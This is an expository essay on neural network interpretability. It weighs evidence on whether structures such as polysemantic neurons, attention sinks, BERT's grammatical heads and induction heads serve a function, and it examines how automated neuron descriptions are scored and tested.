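In models with up to 345 million parameters, removing neurons that distinguish between senses of a word changed the predictions three to five times as much as removing neurons that don't, or random ones. At 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was between 1.2 and 2.1. The changes were tiny in absolute terms, but they are evidence that these models use the information they encode about a word's sense.

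### Neurons with several meanings

Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron in an image classifier that responded strongly to both lipstick and wild boars, and another that responded to hedge mazes and toy terriers. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If someone labels the first neuron a "lipstick detector", is its response to boars part of its function or a byproduct?

On one account, sharing a neuron is useful because it saves space. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions if the features rarely occur together. They called this superposition. For a simple illustration, let x₁ and x₂ be features that are each either 0 or 1, and suppose the network has only one number, h, in which to store them:

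h = x₁ − x₂

The network can recover x₁ as max(h, 0) and x₂ as max(−h, 0). This fails only when both features are present, because h is then 0 and both outputs are wrong. If each feature independently occurs 1% of the time, both occur in one input out of 10,000. A network that used h for x₁ alone would miss x₂ in one input out of 100.

The rival account is that features can end up sharing a neuron by chance. Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, show that this can happen even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. In their toy network, each feature starts with small random weights to all the neurons. Training strengthens each weight w in proportion to its size, while a penalty that favours sparse activity pulls every weight down at the same rate λ. For a positive weight, leaving out constants and interference from other features,

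rate of change of w = (1 − s) w − λ

where s is the sum of the squares of that feature's weights. A weight grows only if it is larger than λ/(1 − s). As s approaches 1 this threshold rises, until only one weight is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

With m neurons, two features have a 1/m chance of sharing the same strongest neuron. In about half of these cases their weights have opposite signs, so they don't interfere and the sharing lasts. With n features, the expected number of lasting pairs is therefore about

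n(n − 1) / (4m)

For 256 features, this gives about 64 pairs with 256 neurons and still about four with 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues found the same trend in simulations. However, their inputs contained only one feature at a time, so sharing a neuron did not hurt the network's performance. Features that sometimes occur together might not keep sharing a neuron.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) accepts both accounts and reports how common polysemantic neurons are in GPT-2. The paper lists the 30% of neurons most active for each class of text, and finds that the lists for positive and negative film reviews overlap by more than 60%. Two random lists of that length would share about 30% of their neurons. But the neurons in both lists may respond to something both kinds of review share, such as words about films, so the overlap does not show that these neurons have unrelated meanings.

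*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a third account, in which polysemanticity comes from the choice of coordinates. If a network represents "noun", "singular" and "animal" in three separate directions that don't line up with individual neurons, each neuron will respond to a mixture of the three. On this view the mixed responses need not have a function, because the single neuron was the wrong thing to describe.

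This works best for parts of a network where any set of coordinates would do equally well. Many neurons apply a nonlinear function to their own value, so the choice of coordinates affects the result. For example, replacing negative numbers with zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), but rotating the coordinates before this step and rotating them back afterwards generally gives a different answer.

Training a wider network doesn't easily distinguish the superposition account from the chance account, because extra neurons should reduce sharing on both. In a toy network where the features are known, researchers could instead choose starting weights so that no two features have the same strongest neuron. If sharing is accidental, most of it should disappear without raising the loss. If the network has too few neurons to represent the features separately, features should come to share neurons anyway,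 or the loss should rise. In a large model nobody has a complete list of features, so researchers would have to penalise some indirect sign of sharing.

### Why models attend to the first token

In most language models, many attention heads give much of their attention to the first token of the text, even when that token is meaningless. Researchers call this an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang et al., 2024) reports sinks even in a model with 14 million parameters. In Meta's LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average when processing ordinary text. On random tokens, 91% did, so the pattern depends little on the text's content.

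Gu and colleagues attribute sinks at least partly to softmax, the formula that makes a head's attention weights add up to one. A head that has nothing relevant to read must still put its attention somewhere. Its output is

α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃ + …

where αⱼ is the attention on token j and vⱼ is the vector it draws from that token. In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's vector is unusually small. If that token gets 0.95 of the attention and the other vectors have length 1 at most, those other tokens can contribute a total length of no more than 0.05. The head is then almost switched off.

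To test this account, Gu and colleagues trained models with sigmoid attention, which scores each token separately, so the weights don't have to add up to one. No sinks formed in models with up to a billion parameters. If sinks had formed, that would have been evidence against the account.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies a simple task in which a model must combine information from the text when it reaches a trigger token and output zero everywhere else. It proves that any softmax attention model that solves this task must form a sink, however it was trained. A form of attention that lacks the sum-to-one rule can solve it without a sink.

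In this proof the sink has a function, because the task requires the head to switch off. But sinks might also form when no task requires them. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model and under certain assumptions, gradient descent pushes all the attention onto one token. Researchers could compare the two explanations by training a softmax model on a task that never requires its heads to switch off. If sinks still formed, that would suggest they are a side effect of optimisation.

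Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks protect a model from "over-mixing", so a head might help the model by switching off. Attention mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing makes the tokens' representations alike. If each layer moves one token's value a tenth of the way towards another's, only about 4% of the original difference is left after 30 layers. If each layer moves it a hundredth of the way instead, about 74% is left.

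They write that attention sinks "must provide an important mechanism for processing the context" because sinks are widespread and arise without anyone designing them. But being widespread doesn't show that a structure is useful. Every dome on rounded arches has spandrels, which Gould and Lewontin described as a byproduct of the design.

Barbero and colleagues also derive predictions, which is more persuasive. Longer texts and larger models should cause more mixing and therefore more sinks. In their experiments, models with about 120 million parameters formed almost no sinks when trained on stretches of 128 tokens, and many more when trained on longer stretches. In Meta's LLaMA 3.1 models, the share of heads that gave the first token more than 0.8 of their attention was 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion.

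The result about length doesn't clearly support over-mixing, because a longer text also contains more tokens that are irrelevant to any given head. The evidence about size is mixed. Gu and colleagues compared five model families and found that sinks became more common with size in only one, though they used the lower threshold of 0.3.

Barbero and colleagues also changed one word, "greatest" to "best", in a text given to Google's Gemma 7B. The change affected the other tokens' representations much more when the researchers removed the marker that normally opens the text, which also removed the sink. The over-mixing account predicts this, but a model that has always seen the marker may behave oddly without it anyway.

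In another experiment, they trained a model with the marker always in first position. When they then removed the marker, the share of heads with a sink fell from 91% to almost zero and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. The typical probability the model gave the right token thus fell from about 1 in 15 to about 1 in 1,900. But a model trained without a fixed marker had a loss of 2.70, and its sink formed on whatever token came first. The damage therefore shows only that the first model had come to depend on the marker during training.

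Barbero and colleagues claim that sinks are "necessary for effective long-context learning". The relevant comparison for that claim is with a model that learned without sinks, and neither model had. Qiu and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025). They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. In models with up to 15 billion parameters, the gates greatly reduced the sinks. Performance improved, and the models worked better on texts longer than those they had trained on.

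Strong sinks are therefore not necessary for good performance, even on long texts. But a gate near zero also switches a head off, so ordinary models may still use sinks for that purpose. If they do, sinks should nearly disappear when heads have another way to switch off, as they did with gating. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends strongly to an apostrophe when one has just appeared, and to the opening marker otherwise. The head draws a large vector from the apostrophe but only a small one from the marker, so it does almost nothing until an apostrophe appears.

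Other researchers have read the same pattern as a sign that a head is dispensable. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary* describes a 2026 method that makes models smaller by removing heads with strong sinks. But a test on text with few apostrophes could make the apostrophe head look useless only because the text rarely activated it.

The extremely large activations that often accompany sinks may have a separate explanation. According to other 2026 work that the same paper cites, changing how a network rescales its activations can suppress these large activations without removing the sinks, so the sinks do not seem to depend on them.

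### Preventing a structure from forming

The selectivity penalty and gated attention are both versions of a general test, which is to prevent a structure from forming and see whether the capacity suffers. A good version also includes a control, in which researchers make a comparable change to training that leaves the structure alone:

cost of prevention = loss without the structure − loss in the control

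If altering the network barely reduces that capacity, the claim that networks need the structure for it is false. The ordinary network may still use the structure, though, because something else may have taken over in the altered one, as the gates did. Researchers can look for a replacement, as Leavitt and Morcos did when they searched combinations of neurons.

A large drop in performance doesn't prove that the structure was useful, since the change that removed it may have done other damage. A control helps only if it does the same side damage. Such a control is hard to find for a change of architecture, because adding a gate alters much more than the attention sinks.

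Whether a property looks like a function or a byproduct also depends on which capacity researchers measure. In a follow-up study that Ranadive and colleagues describe, Leavitt and Morcos found that lower selectivity made networks more robust to natural distortions of images, while higher selectivity made them more robust to deliberate attacks. Someone who measured only accuracy on ordinary images might call selectivity useless and miss its role in resisting attacks.

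A structure that began as a byproduct can acquire a use. Suppose that early in training, gradient descent creates an attention sink by pushing attention onto the first token, where it serves no purpose, and some heads later come to rely on the sink to switch off. The sink would then have a causal role, but that role would not explain why it first appeared. Preventing sinks from the start of training would not reveal this history. Researchers would have to test at several checkpoints whether the model depended on the sink yet.

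Like the byproduct account that Lloyd defends, a byproduct account of part of a network has to make predictions. The claim that attention sinks come from the sum-to-one rule predicted that Gu and colleagues' sigmoid models would have no sinks. Calling a structure "a side effect of training" makes no such prediction, because training shaped nearly everything in the network. Anyone who calls a subject-tracking head a byproduct should therefore say what it is a byproduct of, and what change to the network or its training would remove the head without making verb agreement worse.

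## Evidence from the training process

Each female tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird, lays eggs with her own pattern of swirls and speckles. The first European scientists to see the eggs thought the markings hid them in the nest, but camouflage doesn't explain why the pattern differs from female to female. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton proposed that the markings work like a signature. The cuckoo finch lays its eggs in the nests of other birds, especially prinias, and a prinia that recognises her own pattern can tell which egg isn't hers.

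Naomi Saphra tells this story in *The Parable of the Prinia’s Egg*, which draws on Nick Davies's book *Cuckoo*, because she thinks AI researchers can learn from how biologists settled the matter. The camouflage explanation rested only on looking at eggs, whereas Swynnerton's gained support from several other findings:

- The cuckoo finch's favourite hosts have more individual markings than other nesting birds.
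- Nesting birds in Africa and Australia, where such parasites have a long history, lay more elaborately marked eggs than birds in Europe, where the history is shorter.
- When a host species spread to an island without these parasites, its eggs gradually lost their intricate markings over later generations.

The island finding is the most direct evidence about why the markings exist. If the markings were camouflage, they should persist wherever predators still look for eggs, even without parasites. However, no experimenter chose which birds went to the islands, and an island without parasites may also have fewer predators. The comparison between continents is weaker still, because Africa and Europe differ in many other ways.

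### Six kinds of evidence

Saphra sorts evidence by how researchers obtain it. Observational evidence comes from watching a system, correlational evidence from comparing systems that happen to vary, and causal evidence from changing something or finding a case where it changed naturally. Each kind can come from the finished system or from its development. Her main example from AI is a set of attention heads in BERT that track grammatical relations between words.

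| Evidence | Prinia eggs | Heads that follow grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Finished system, observational | The eggs look hard to see in a nest | Some heads link grammatically related words |
| Finished system, correlational | Favourite hosts have more individual markings | Across 25 seeds, no clear relation to grammatical ability |
| Finished system, causal | None listed | Removing such heads does more damage than removing others |
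| Development, observational | Markings are more elaborate where parasites have a longer history | The heads appear just before grammatical ability |
| Development, correlational | None listed | None listed |
| Development, causal | Markings fade on islands without parasites | Suppressing the heads during training harms grammar |

To fill the empty cell for the heads, researchers could train many networks from different seeds and check whether those that form the heads early also learn grammar early. They would need checkpoints saved during every run, but MultiBERTs, the public collection with 25 seeds, has these for only five.

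Researchers can test match claims and use claims on a finished network. The last row is most directly relevant to an origin claim, such as the claim that a head exists because following grammar lowered the loss.

### Grammar in BERT's attention heads

BERT learns by filling in words hidden from a text, and its attention heads can use words on both sides of the gap. In "The bird builds ugly nests", one head might link "ugly" to "nests" while another links "builds" to "nests". Clark and colleagues reported in 2019 that certain heads in BERT specialise in relations like these. In the same year, Voita and colleagues found that removing such heads from a translation network damaged it more than removing other heads did. Applying this result to BERT assumes that the two networks are alike in this respect.

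Saphra thinks neither finding shows that the heads matter for grammar. The heads may have mattered only early in training and then become vestiges that other components have adjusted to. Suppose one of these heads still adds 5 to some total, and a later component subtracts 5. The two cancel out, but removing only the head leaves an error of −5.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues (2023) looked for stronger evidence in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. To measure how well the heads follow grammar, for each word they found the other word that a head linked it to most strongly. For each grammatical relation, they kept the head that was right most often. The network's attachment score is the share of words for which the chosen heads find the right partner.

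The study measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A network gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, for example "These patients do respect themselves" over "These patients do respect himself". Guessing would score 0.5.

Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation across the 25 MultiBERTs networks between the attachment score and either the loss or the BLiMP score. The R² values they report, −2,821 and −317, cannot be squared correlations, which lie between 0 and 1. Their plots, which show no clear pattern, are better evidence.

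Even so, a missing correlation is weak evidence that the heads are useless. All 25 networks had developed heads of this kind, and the differences between them may have been too small to matter, even if every network needed such heads.

The picture changed when the team followed training. They defined the onset of a change in a measure f as the time t at which its curve bends upwards most sharply:

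bend at t = [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

In three training runs with different seeds, the attachment score rose sharply about 20,000 steps in, while the loss fell steeply. The BLiMP score rose abruptly as the attachment score levelled off. The search for the best heads was the same at every checkpoint, so a lucky match among many heads can't explain why the attachment score rose when it did.

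The attention patterns appeared before the grammatical ability, which is evidence that they aren't a side effect of it. But some other change at around step 20,000 could have caused both.

### Training with the heads suppressed or promoted

To test for a common cause, Chen and colleagues trained new networks with an extra term in the loss:

loss = word-prediction loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

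For each linked pair, the term uses the strongest attention from any head in each direction. A positive λ penalises this attention and suppresses the structure, while a negative λ promotes it. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Training | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
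| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

When suppression lasted throughout training, the abrupt rise in grammatical ability never occurred. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the effect as a delay, but the BLiMP score was lower at 300,000 steps than at 100,000. At 300,000 steps, the gap between the average scores with suppression and with ordinary training was 0.13, which is large but uncertain because both averages have a standard error of 0.05.

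Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability. But a score of 0.62 is well above guessing, so the networks learned some grammar without it. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the suppressed networks eventually developed other ways to represent some of what they had missed.

Brief suppression at the start seemed to help. After 100,000 steps, the networks with 3,000 steps of suppression had a slightly lower loss than the ordinary ones, but the advantage had gone by 300,000 steps. The team had picked 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss at 100,000 steps among the durations they tried, which favours it in the comparison.

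They explain the early benefit as the result of competition between the structure and another strategy. Networks under suppression improved suddenly at about step 6,000, apparently by making more use of distant words. Ending the suppression in the middle of this improvement produced the worst networks on every measure. Forming the heads early may therefore have a temporary cost, whatever they contribute to grammar.

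### Could the penalty harm grammar by another route?

General damage from the extra term is not enough to explain the suppressed networks' worse grammar. The networks trained to promote the structure had a much worse loss than ordinary networks. At 100,000 steps, the typical probability they gave a hidden word was about 1 in 11, rather than 1 in 6, yet their BLiMP scores were as good as those of ordinary networks. The suppressed networks had a better loss than the promoted ones but did worse on grammar.

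A more specific side effect is harder to exclude. The networks' grammar may have suffered because they lost information about nearby words in general. Grammatically linked words are often neighbours, as with "ugly" and "nests", and the penalty applies to attention between them whatever its purpose. A head that linked "drink" to "tea" because of their meanings would be penalised as much as one that linked a verb to its object. In the suppressed networks, nearby words no longer received most of the attention. Penalising attention between pairs that are equally close but not grammatically linked would help to test this explanation.

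Chen and colleagues accept that the penalty may have affected something closely associated with the structure rather than the structure itself. They point out that when they made the structure appear at different times, grammatical ability still emerged after it. This makes an unrelated side effect less likely, but it does not rule out an associated factor that shifts along with the structure, such as attention to nearby words.

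Continuous suppression also doesn't show when the network needs the heads. Because the penalty lasted until the end of training, the networks may have lacked something they needed either to learn grammar or to apply it. Temporary suppression can help distinguish these possibilities. When the team lifted the penalty after the alternative strategy had taken hold, the attachment score never made its usual jump, but performance suffered only limited damage. A network can therefore perform reasonably well without the heads appearing suddenly, though these networks may have formed similar heads gradually.

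These runs remove the structure and measure grammar, so they show whether grammar depends on the structure, but they don't directly test the origin claim. To test whether the heads exist because they help with grammar, researchers would have to remove that benefit and see whether the heads still form. The islands without parasites provide this kind of test, because the markings lost their supposed benefit there and then faded.

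### Induction heads and in-context learning

Researchers have run both sorts of test on induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that these heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large language models. By in-context learning they meant that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than early ones, and they measured it as

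in-context learning = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short period, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. A difference of 0.4 means the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period. Single-layer models never formed them and never improved much on this measure.

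Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. An induction head has to find a token by what came before it, and normally an earlier layer must first pass that information along. Each token has a "key", a vector that heads use to decide where to attend. The researchers let each head mix a token's key with that of the token before:

new keyⱼ = s · keyⱼ + (1 − s) · keyⱼ₋₁

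where training sets s between 0 and 1. One layer was now enough for an induction head. One-layer models acquired the in-context learning that they otherwise lacked, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The result could have gone the other way, so this was a real test of the link.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports that removing induction heads from small models without feed-forward layers eliminated almost all in-context learning, but it has no such ablations for its largest models. It also had only about 15 checkpoints for each of those, so events at somewhat different times could look simultaneous. The paper suggests a possible common cause, that models might at this point learn to combine layers in general, with induction heads as only one result. It also warns that the mechanism could change later in training even if the in-context learning score stayed the same.

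### Other heads do more of the work

In-context learning more often means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should continue with "Cairo". The model can't get that answer by copying, because "Cairo" does not appear in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. To find the function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

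In seven of 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function vector heads had no heads in common. In the other five, the two groups overlapped by 5 to 15%. But function vector heads typically scored higher as induction heads than 90 to 95% of all heads. Removing induction heads could therefore damage the model by removing heads that also encoded the task.

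To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this hurt performance on few-example tasks about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still hurt performance substantially. On the measure Olsson and colleagues used, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters.

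The original claim therefore combined two capacities. The ablations are consistent with induction heads improving predictions over a long text, but they refute the claim that larger, fully trained models use these heads to learn tasks from examples, except where a head performs both functions. The two kinds of head were about equally important in the smallest model, so testing only that model would have led to the wrong conclusion about the larger ones.

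In training checkpoints of the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier, and their induction scores fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They conjecture that induction heads make it easier for the more complex function vector heads to develop.

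Yin and Steinhardt also consider a rival conjecture, that some heads serve as both induction and function vector heads, and their induction scores fall as their attention spreads over more uses. They think this fits poorly with the damage caused by removing function vector heads that have low induction scores. The scaffold conjecture also has trouble explaining some of these heads, because a few had low induction scores throughout training. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop.

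### Taking away the reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025). They trained a billion-parameter model on ordinary text but ignored the loss on any token that completed a pair of adjacent tokens already seen in the text. Once "Durs" and "leys" had appeared together, for example, predicting "leys" after a later "Durs" did not count towards the loss. This rule excluded 31.7% of the tokens.

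After 5,000 training steps, an ordinary model continued a repeated sequence of random tokens with 93.7% accuracy, while the new model reached 13.3%. A control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, reached 93.5%, so the reduced training signal doesn't explain the drop. The new model also developed fewer and weaker induction heads.

If the more complex heads needed induction heads in order to develop, the new model should have done worse on tasks that copying can't solve. Şahin and colleagues tested 34 such tasks, including translating words and naming capitals. The new model's average accuracy was 19.5%, and the ordinary model's was 20.6%. In some tasks, the right answer happened to appear among the examples, so a model could copy it. When the researchers prevented this, the new model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. Both models became able to do the tasks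 at about the same time in training, and function vector heads still developed in the new model.

This is good evidence against the claim that strong induction heads are a necessary scaffold. It isn't conclusive, because the training reduced copying without eliminating it, and weak induction heads may be enough to get the others started. The main comparison also used only one seed for each kind of training. A stricter version, which also ignored tokens similar to earlier ones, suppressed copying further. That model did worse than the ordinary one on most tasks where their scores differed significantly, but with copied answers excluded, it did better on 16 of 26.

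The experiment also casts doubt on the coincidence that started the debate. When Şahin and colleagues computed the difference between tokens 50 and 500 only where copying could not help, the sudden improvement in the ordinary model disappeared. Much of what the original measure recorded as in-context learning was copying, so the measure naturally rose when the heads that copy appeared.

The result is more favourable to induction heads as evidence about their origin. Removing the reward for copying repeated text left fewer and weaker heads of this kind, as the origin claim predicts. But the training rule also made copying harmful. If "Mrs" had always been followed by "Dursley", the model received no credit for predicting another "Mrs Dursley" but was still penalised for failing to predict "Mrs Potter". Copying the earlier continuation was therefore wrong wherever the loss counted. The heads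 may have weakened because training discouraged them, and the random control doesn't address this. A cleaner test would use text in which a word's earlier continuation doesn't help predict its next one.

### Does every explanation need a history?

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a science of AI has to explain how training produces a model's behaviour. They object to what they call "fix it in post", in which developers correct a finished model without asking why it went wrong. In their view, most interpretability research describes what a model computes and neglects why it came to do so. They would measure progress by whether researchers can predict a property of a model before training ends, then change how it develops during training, and eventually design training to produce it.

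They also argue that research across seeds and checkpoints shows how detailed an explanation should be. They cite work by Tigges and colleagues, which found that high-level mechanisms stayed much the same during training while the neurons involved kept changing. If so, "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes something that just happens to be true of one network. This is a good reason for an origin claim to refer to a kind of component rather than a particular neuron. Someone repairing a particular network may still need to know which neuron it is.

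Biderman and colleagues present induction heads as a success for the study of training, and say that a link confirmed throughout training and in different settings deserves confidence. The later experiments make this a mixed example, because studying training corrected the original claim largely by weakening the link between induction heads and learning tasks from examples.

They answer four objections: that engineering works well enough without a theory, that networks are too complex for one, that AI systems can do the research themselves, and that safety problems are too urgent to wait for a theory. They don't discuss some practical and philosophical objections that matter more for functional explanations.

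Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute. The compute needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with 100 times the parameters and 100 times the text needs about 10,000 times as much. Şahin and colleagues based their main results on one seed, even though their model had only a billion parameters. Researchers can retrain smaller models instead, but the results may not carry over to larger ones, since the importance of induction heads for few-example tasks changed with model size.

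Another obstacle is that companies rarely share checkpoints, and even public ones may be too far apart. The MultiBERTs checkpoints were too widely spaced to show when the attachment score rose, so Chen and colleagues had to train their own networks. Outsiders who study a closed model can usually test only what its components do now.

Some claims can be tested on the finished network alone. A researcher who says that a head contributes to verb agreement in the finished network is making no claim about how the head developed. Training history can't establish such a claim, because a head that was essential at step 20,000 may do nothing by the end. Saphra is right that removing a vestige of earlier training can cause damage, but the remedy may be a better intervention on the finished network, such as one that changes only which noun the head attends to.

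## Testing explanations by new predictions and planted answers

A researcher who cannot retrain a model can still test an explanation of it on data that wasn't used to develop the explanation. For example, the researcher can use the explanation to predict what a component will do on new text. The researcher can also test the method that produced the explanation on a network where the right answer is known because someone planted it.

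### Scoring a description by its predictions

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used prediction to score written descriptions of neurons automatically:

1. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron, along with the activation at each token, and writes a short description, such as "days of the week".
2. GPT-4 then receives only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
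3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The team did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. OpenAI reports that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. A low score does not always refute the description, because GPT-4 may have used it to make the wrong predictions. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) say in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that GPT-4 was still worse than people at this step.

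A high score can also mislead, because of how the team chose the test passages. Most neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample might contain no activations. The team therefore mixed the passages that activated the neuron most with random ones, typically five of each.

EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a neuron does this, firing equally strongly each time. In a collection of 50,000 passages, 100 contain "stop", once each, six of them after "don't" and four after "won't". The table compares three descriptions, assuming that three of the five top passages contain "don't stop" and none of the five random ones contains "stop". Precision is how often the neuron fires on tokens that fit the description, so false alarms lower it. Recall is the share of the neuron's activations that fit the description,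 so misses lower it.

| Description | Precision, all passages | Recall, all passages | Correlation, five top and five random | Correlation, all passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the ten passages, the first description gets a perfect score although nine out of ten of its predictions about "stop" are wrong. Only a random passage with "stop" in some other context could expose the error. Such passages make up 0.18% of the collection, so the chance of finding at least one among five random passages is about 0.9%.

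The problem also occurs in real cases. Bills and colleagues credit their teammate Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and first noticing that the descriptions were too broad.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scoring measures by corrupting the labels that mark which inputs fit a good description. They either removed half of the positive labels at random or added enough false ones to double their number. A sound measure should score the corrupted labels lower. When they added false labels, correlation across ordinary inputs fell for 99.9% of neurons, but correlation on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs fell for only 60%. Five measures passed both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues consider passing necessary but not sufficient for a measure to be reliable.

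### Counting false alarms and misses

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's best descriptions more strictly, sampling 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. They looked for false alarms by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put them into sentences. They looked for misses by searching a large collection of text for tokens on which the neuron fired and checking whether those tokens fitted the description.

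Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two, was

F1 = 2 × 0.64 × 0.50 / (0.64 + 0.50) = 0.56

Descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero, so the descriptions matched to their own neurons did contain information about them. But a neuron described as responding to "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" and not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

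Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas OpenAI had said only that its best descriptions account for most of a neuron's strongest activations. Some descriptions may therefore fail this test but still be right about the strongest activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found that a neuron's effect on a network's outputs is spread quite evenly across all inputs, so a description of the strongest activations leaves out much of what the neuron does.

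Vague wording makes some descriptions difficult to test. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". If the neuron does not fire on "pasta", someone can always reply that pasta is not closely enough related to pizza. Huang and colleagues left such ambiguous cases out of their test, so they did not count vagueness against a description. They suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes features in a structured language.

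Even a precise description that predicts every activation supports only a match claim. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might cause later layers to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions to test whether neurons had the causal role their descriptions suggested. For instance, they gave the model "The year after 2023 is" while replacing some neurons' activations with those from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001.

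On most tasks, swapping the neurons with the best-scoring descriptions of the relevant concept had about as much effect as swapping random neurons. Choosing neurons by their descriptions worked better when the descriptions were about numbers, but still far worse than choosing neurons whose activity correlated with the relevant tokens. The comparison with random neurons shows that the descriptions were a poor guide to which groups of neurons mattered. Huang and colleagues also found no task in which swapping a single neuron was enough, but this is weaker evidence against the descriptions, since hundreds of neurons may carry the same information.

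Later methods include the causal test in the score. *SAEExplainer* (2026) strengthens one feature while a model writes, then does the same with two random features. A judge model picks which of the three sets of texts matches the first feature's description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

### Good scores without a description

Predicting an activation for every token is expensive. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that EleutherAI's Delphi system cut the cost by a factor of about 150, partly by using simpler tests. One is fuzzing, the marked-token test that Heap and colleagues used on random networks.

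Xupeng Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked how well someone could do on these tests without seeing the description. In the fuzzing passages from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, the activating passages usually have their strongest activation exactly in the middle, and they differ from the other passages in the number of marks. A rule that only counted marks reached 96.9% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of passage, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the descriptions.

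OpenAI's test data has a similar weakness, because it lists the five most activating passages first. Across 400 neurons, a rule that predicted activity throughout the first five passages and none in the rest had an average correlation of 0.227, against 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, which gave the rule an advantage. The result still shows that a score can come largely from distinguishing active passages from inactive ones, without predicting which token will activate the neuron.

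The descriptions do carry some information, though. Chen cut passages from ordinary text at random points, which removed the clue about position. One commercial model then averaged 0.331 over 49 features with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Shuffling is an easy null model to run, and a score that does not fall when the descriptions are shuffled is no evidence for the description.

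### Networks with planted mechanisms

A description can predict well and still be wrong about how the network works, and an ordinary network has no known answer to check it against. Compiled networks provide one. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Each component then has a function in the same sense as a valve in a pump, because someone decided beforehand what it would do.

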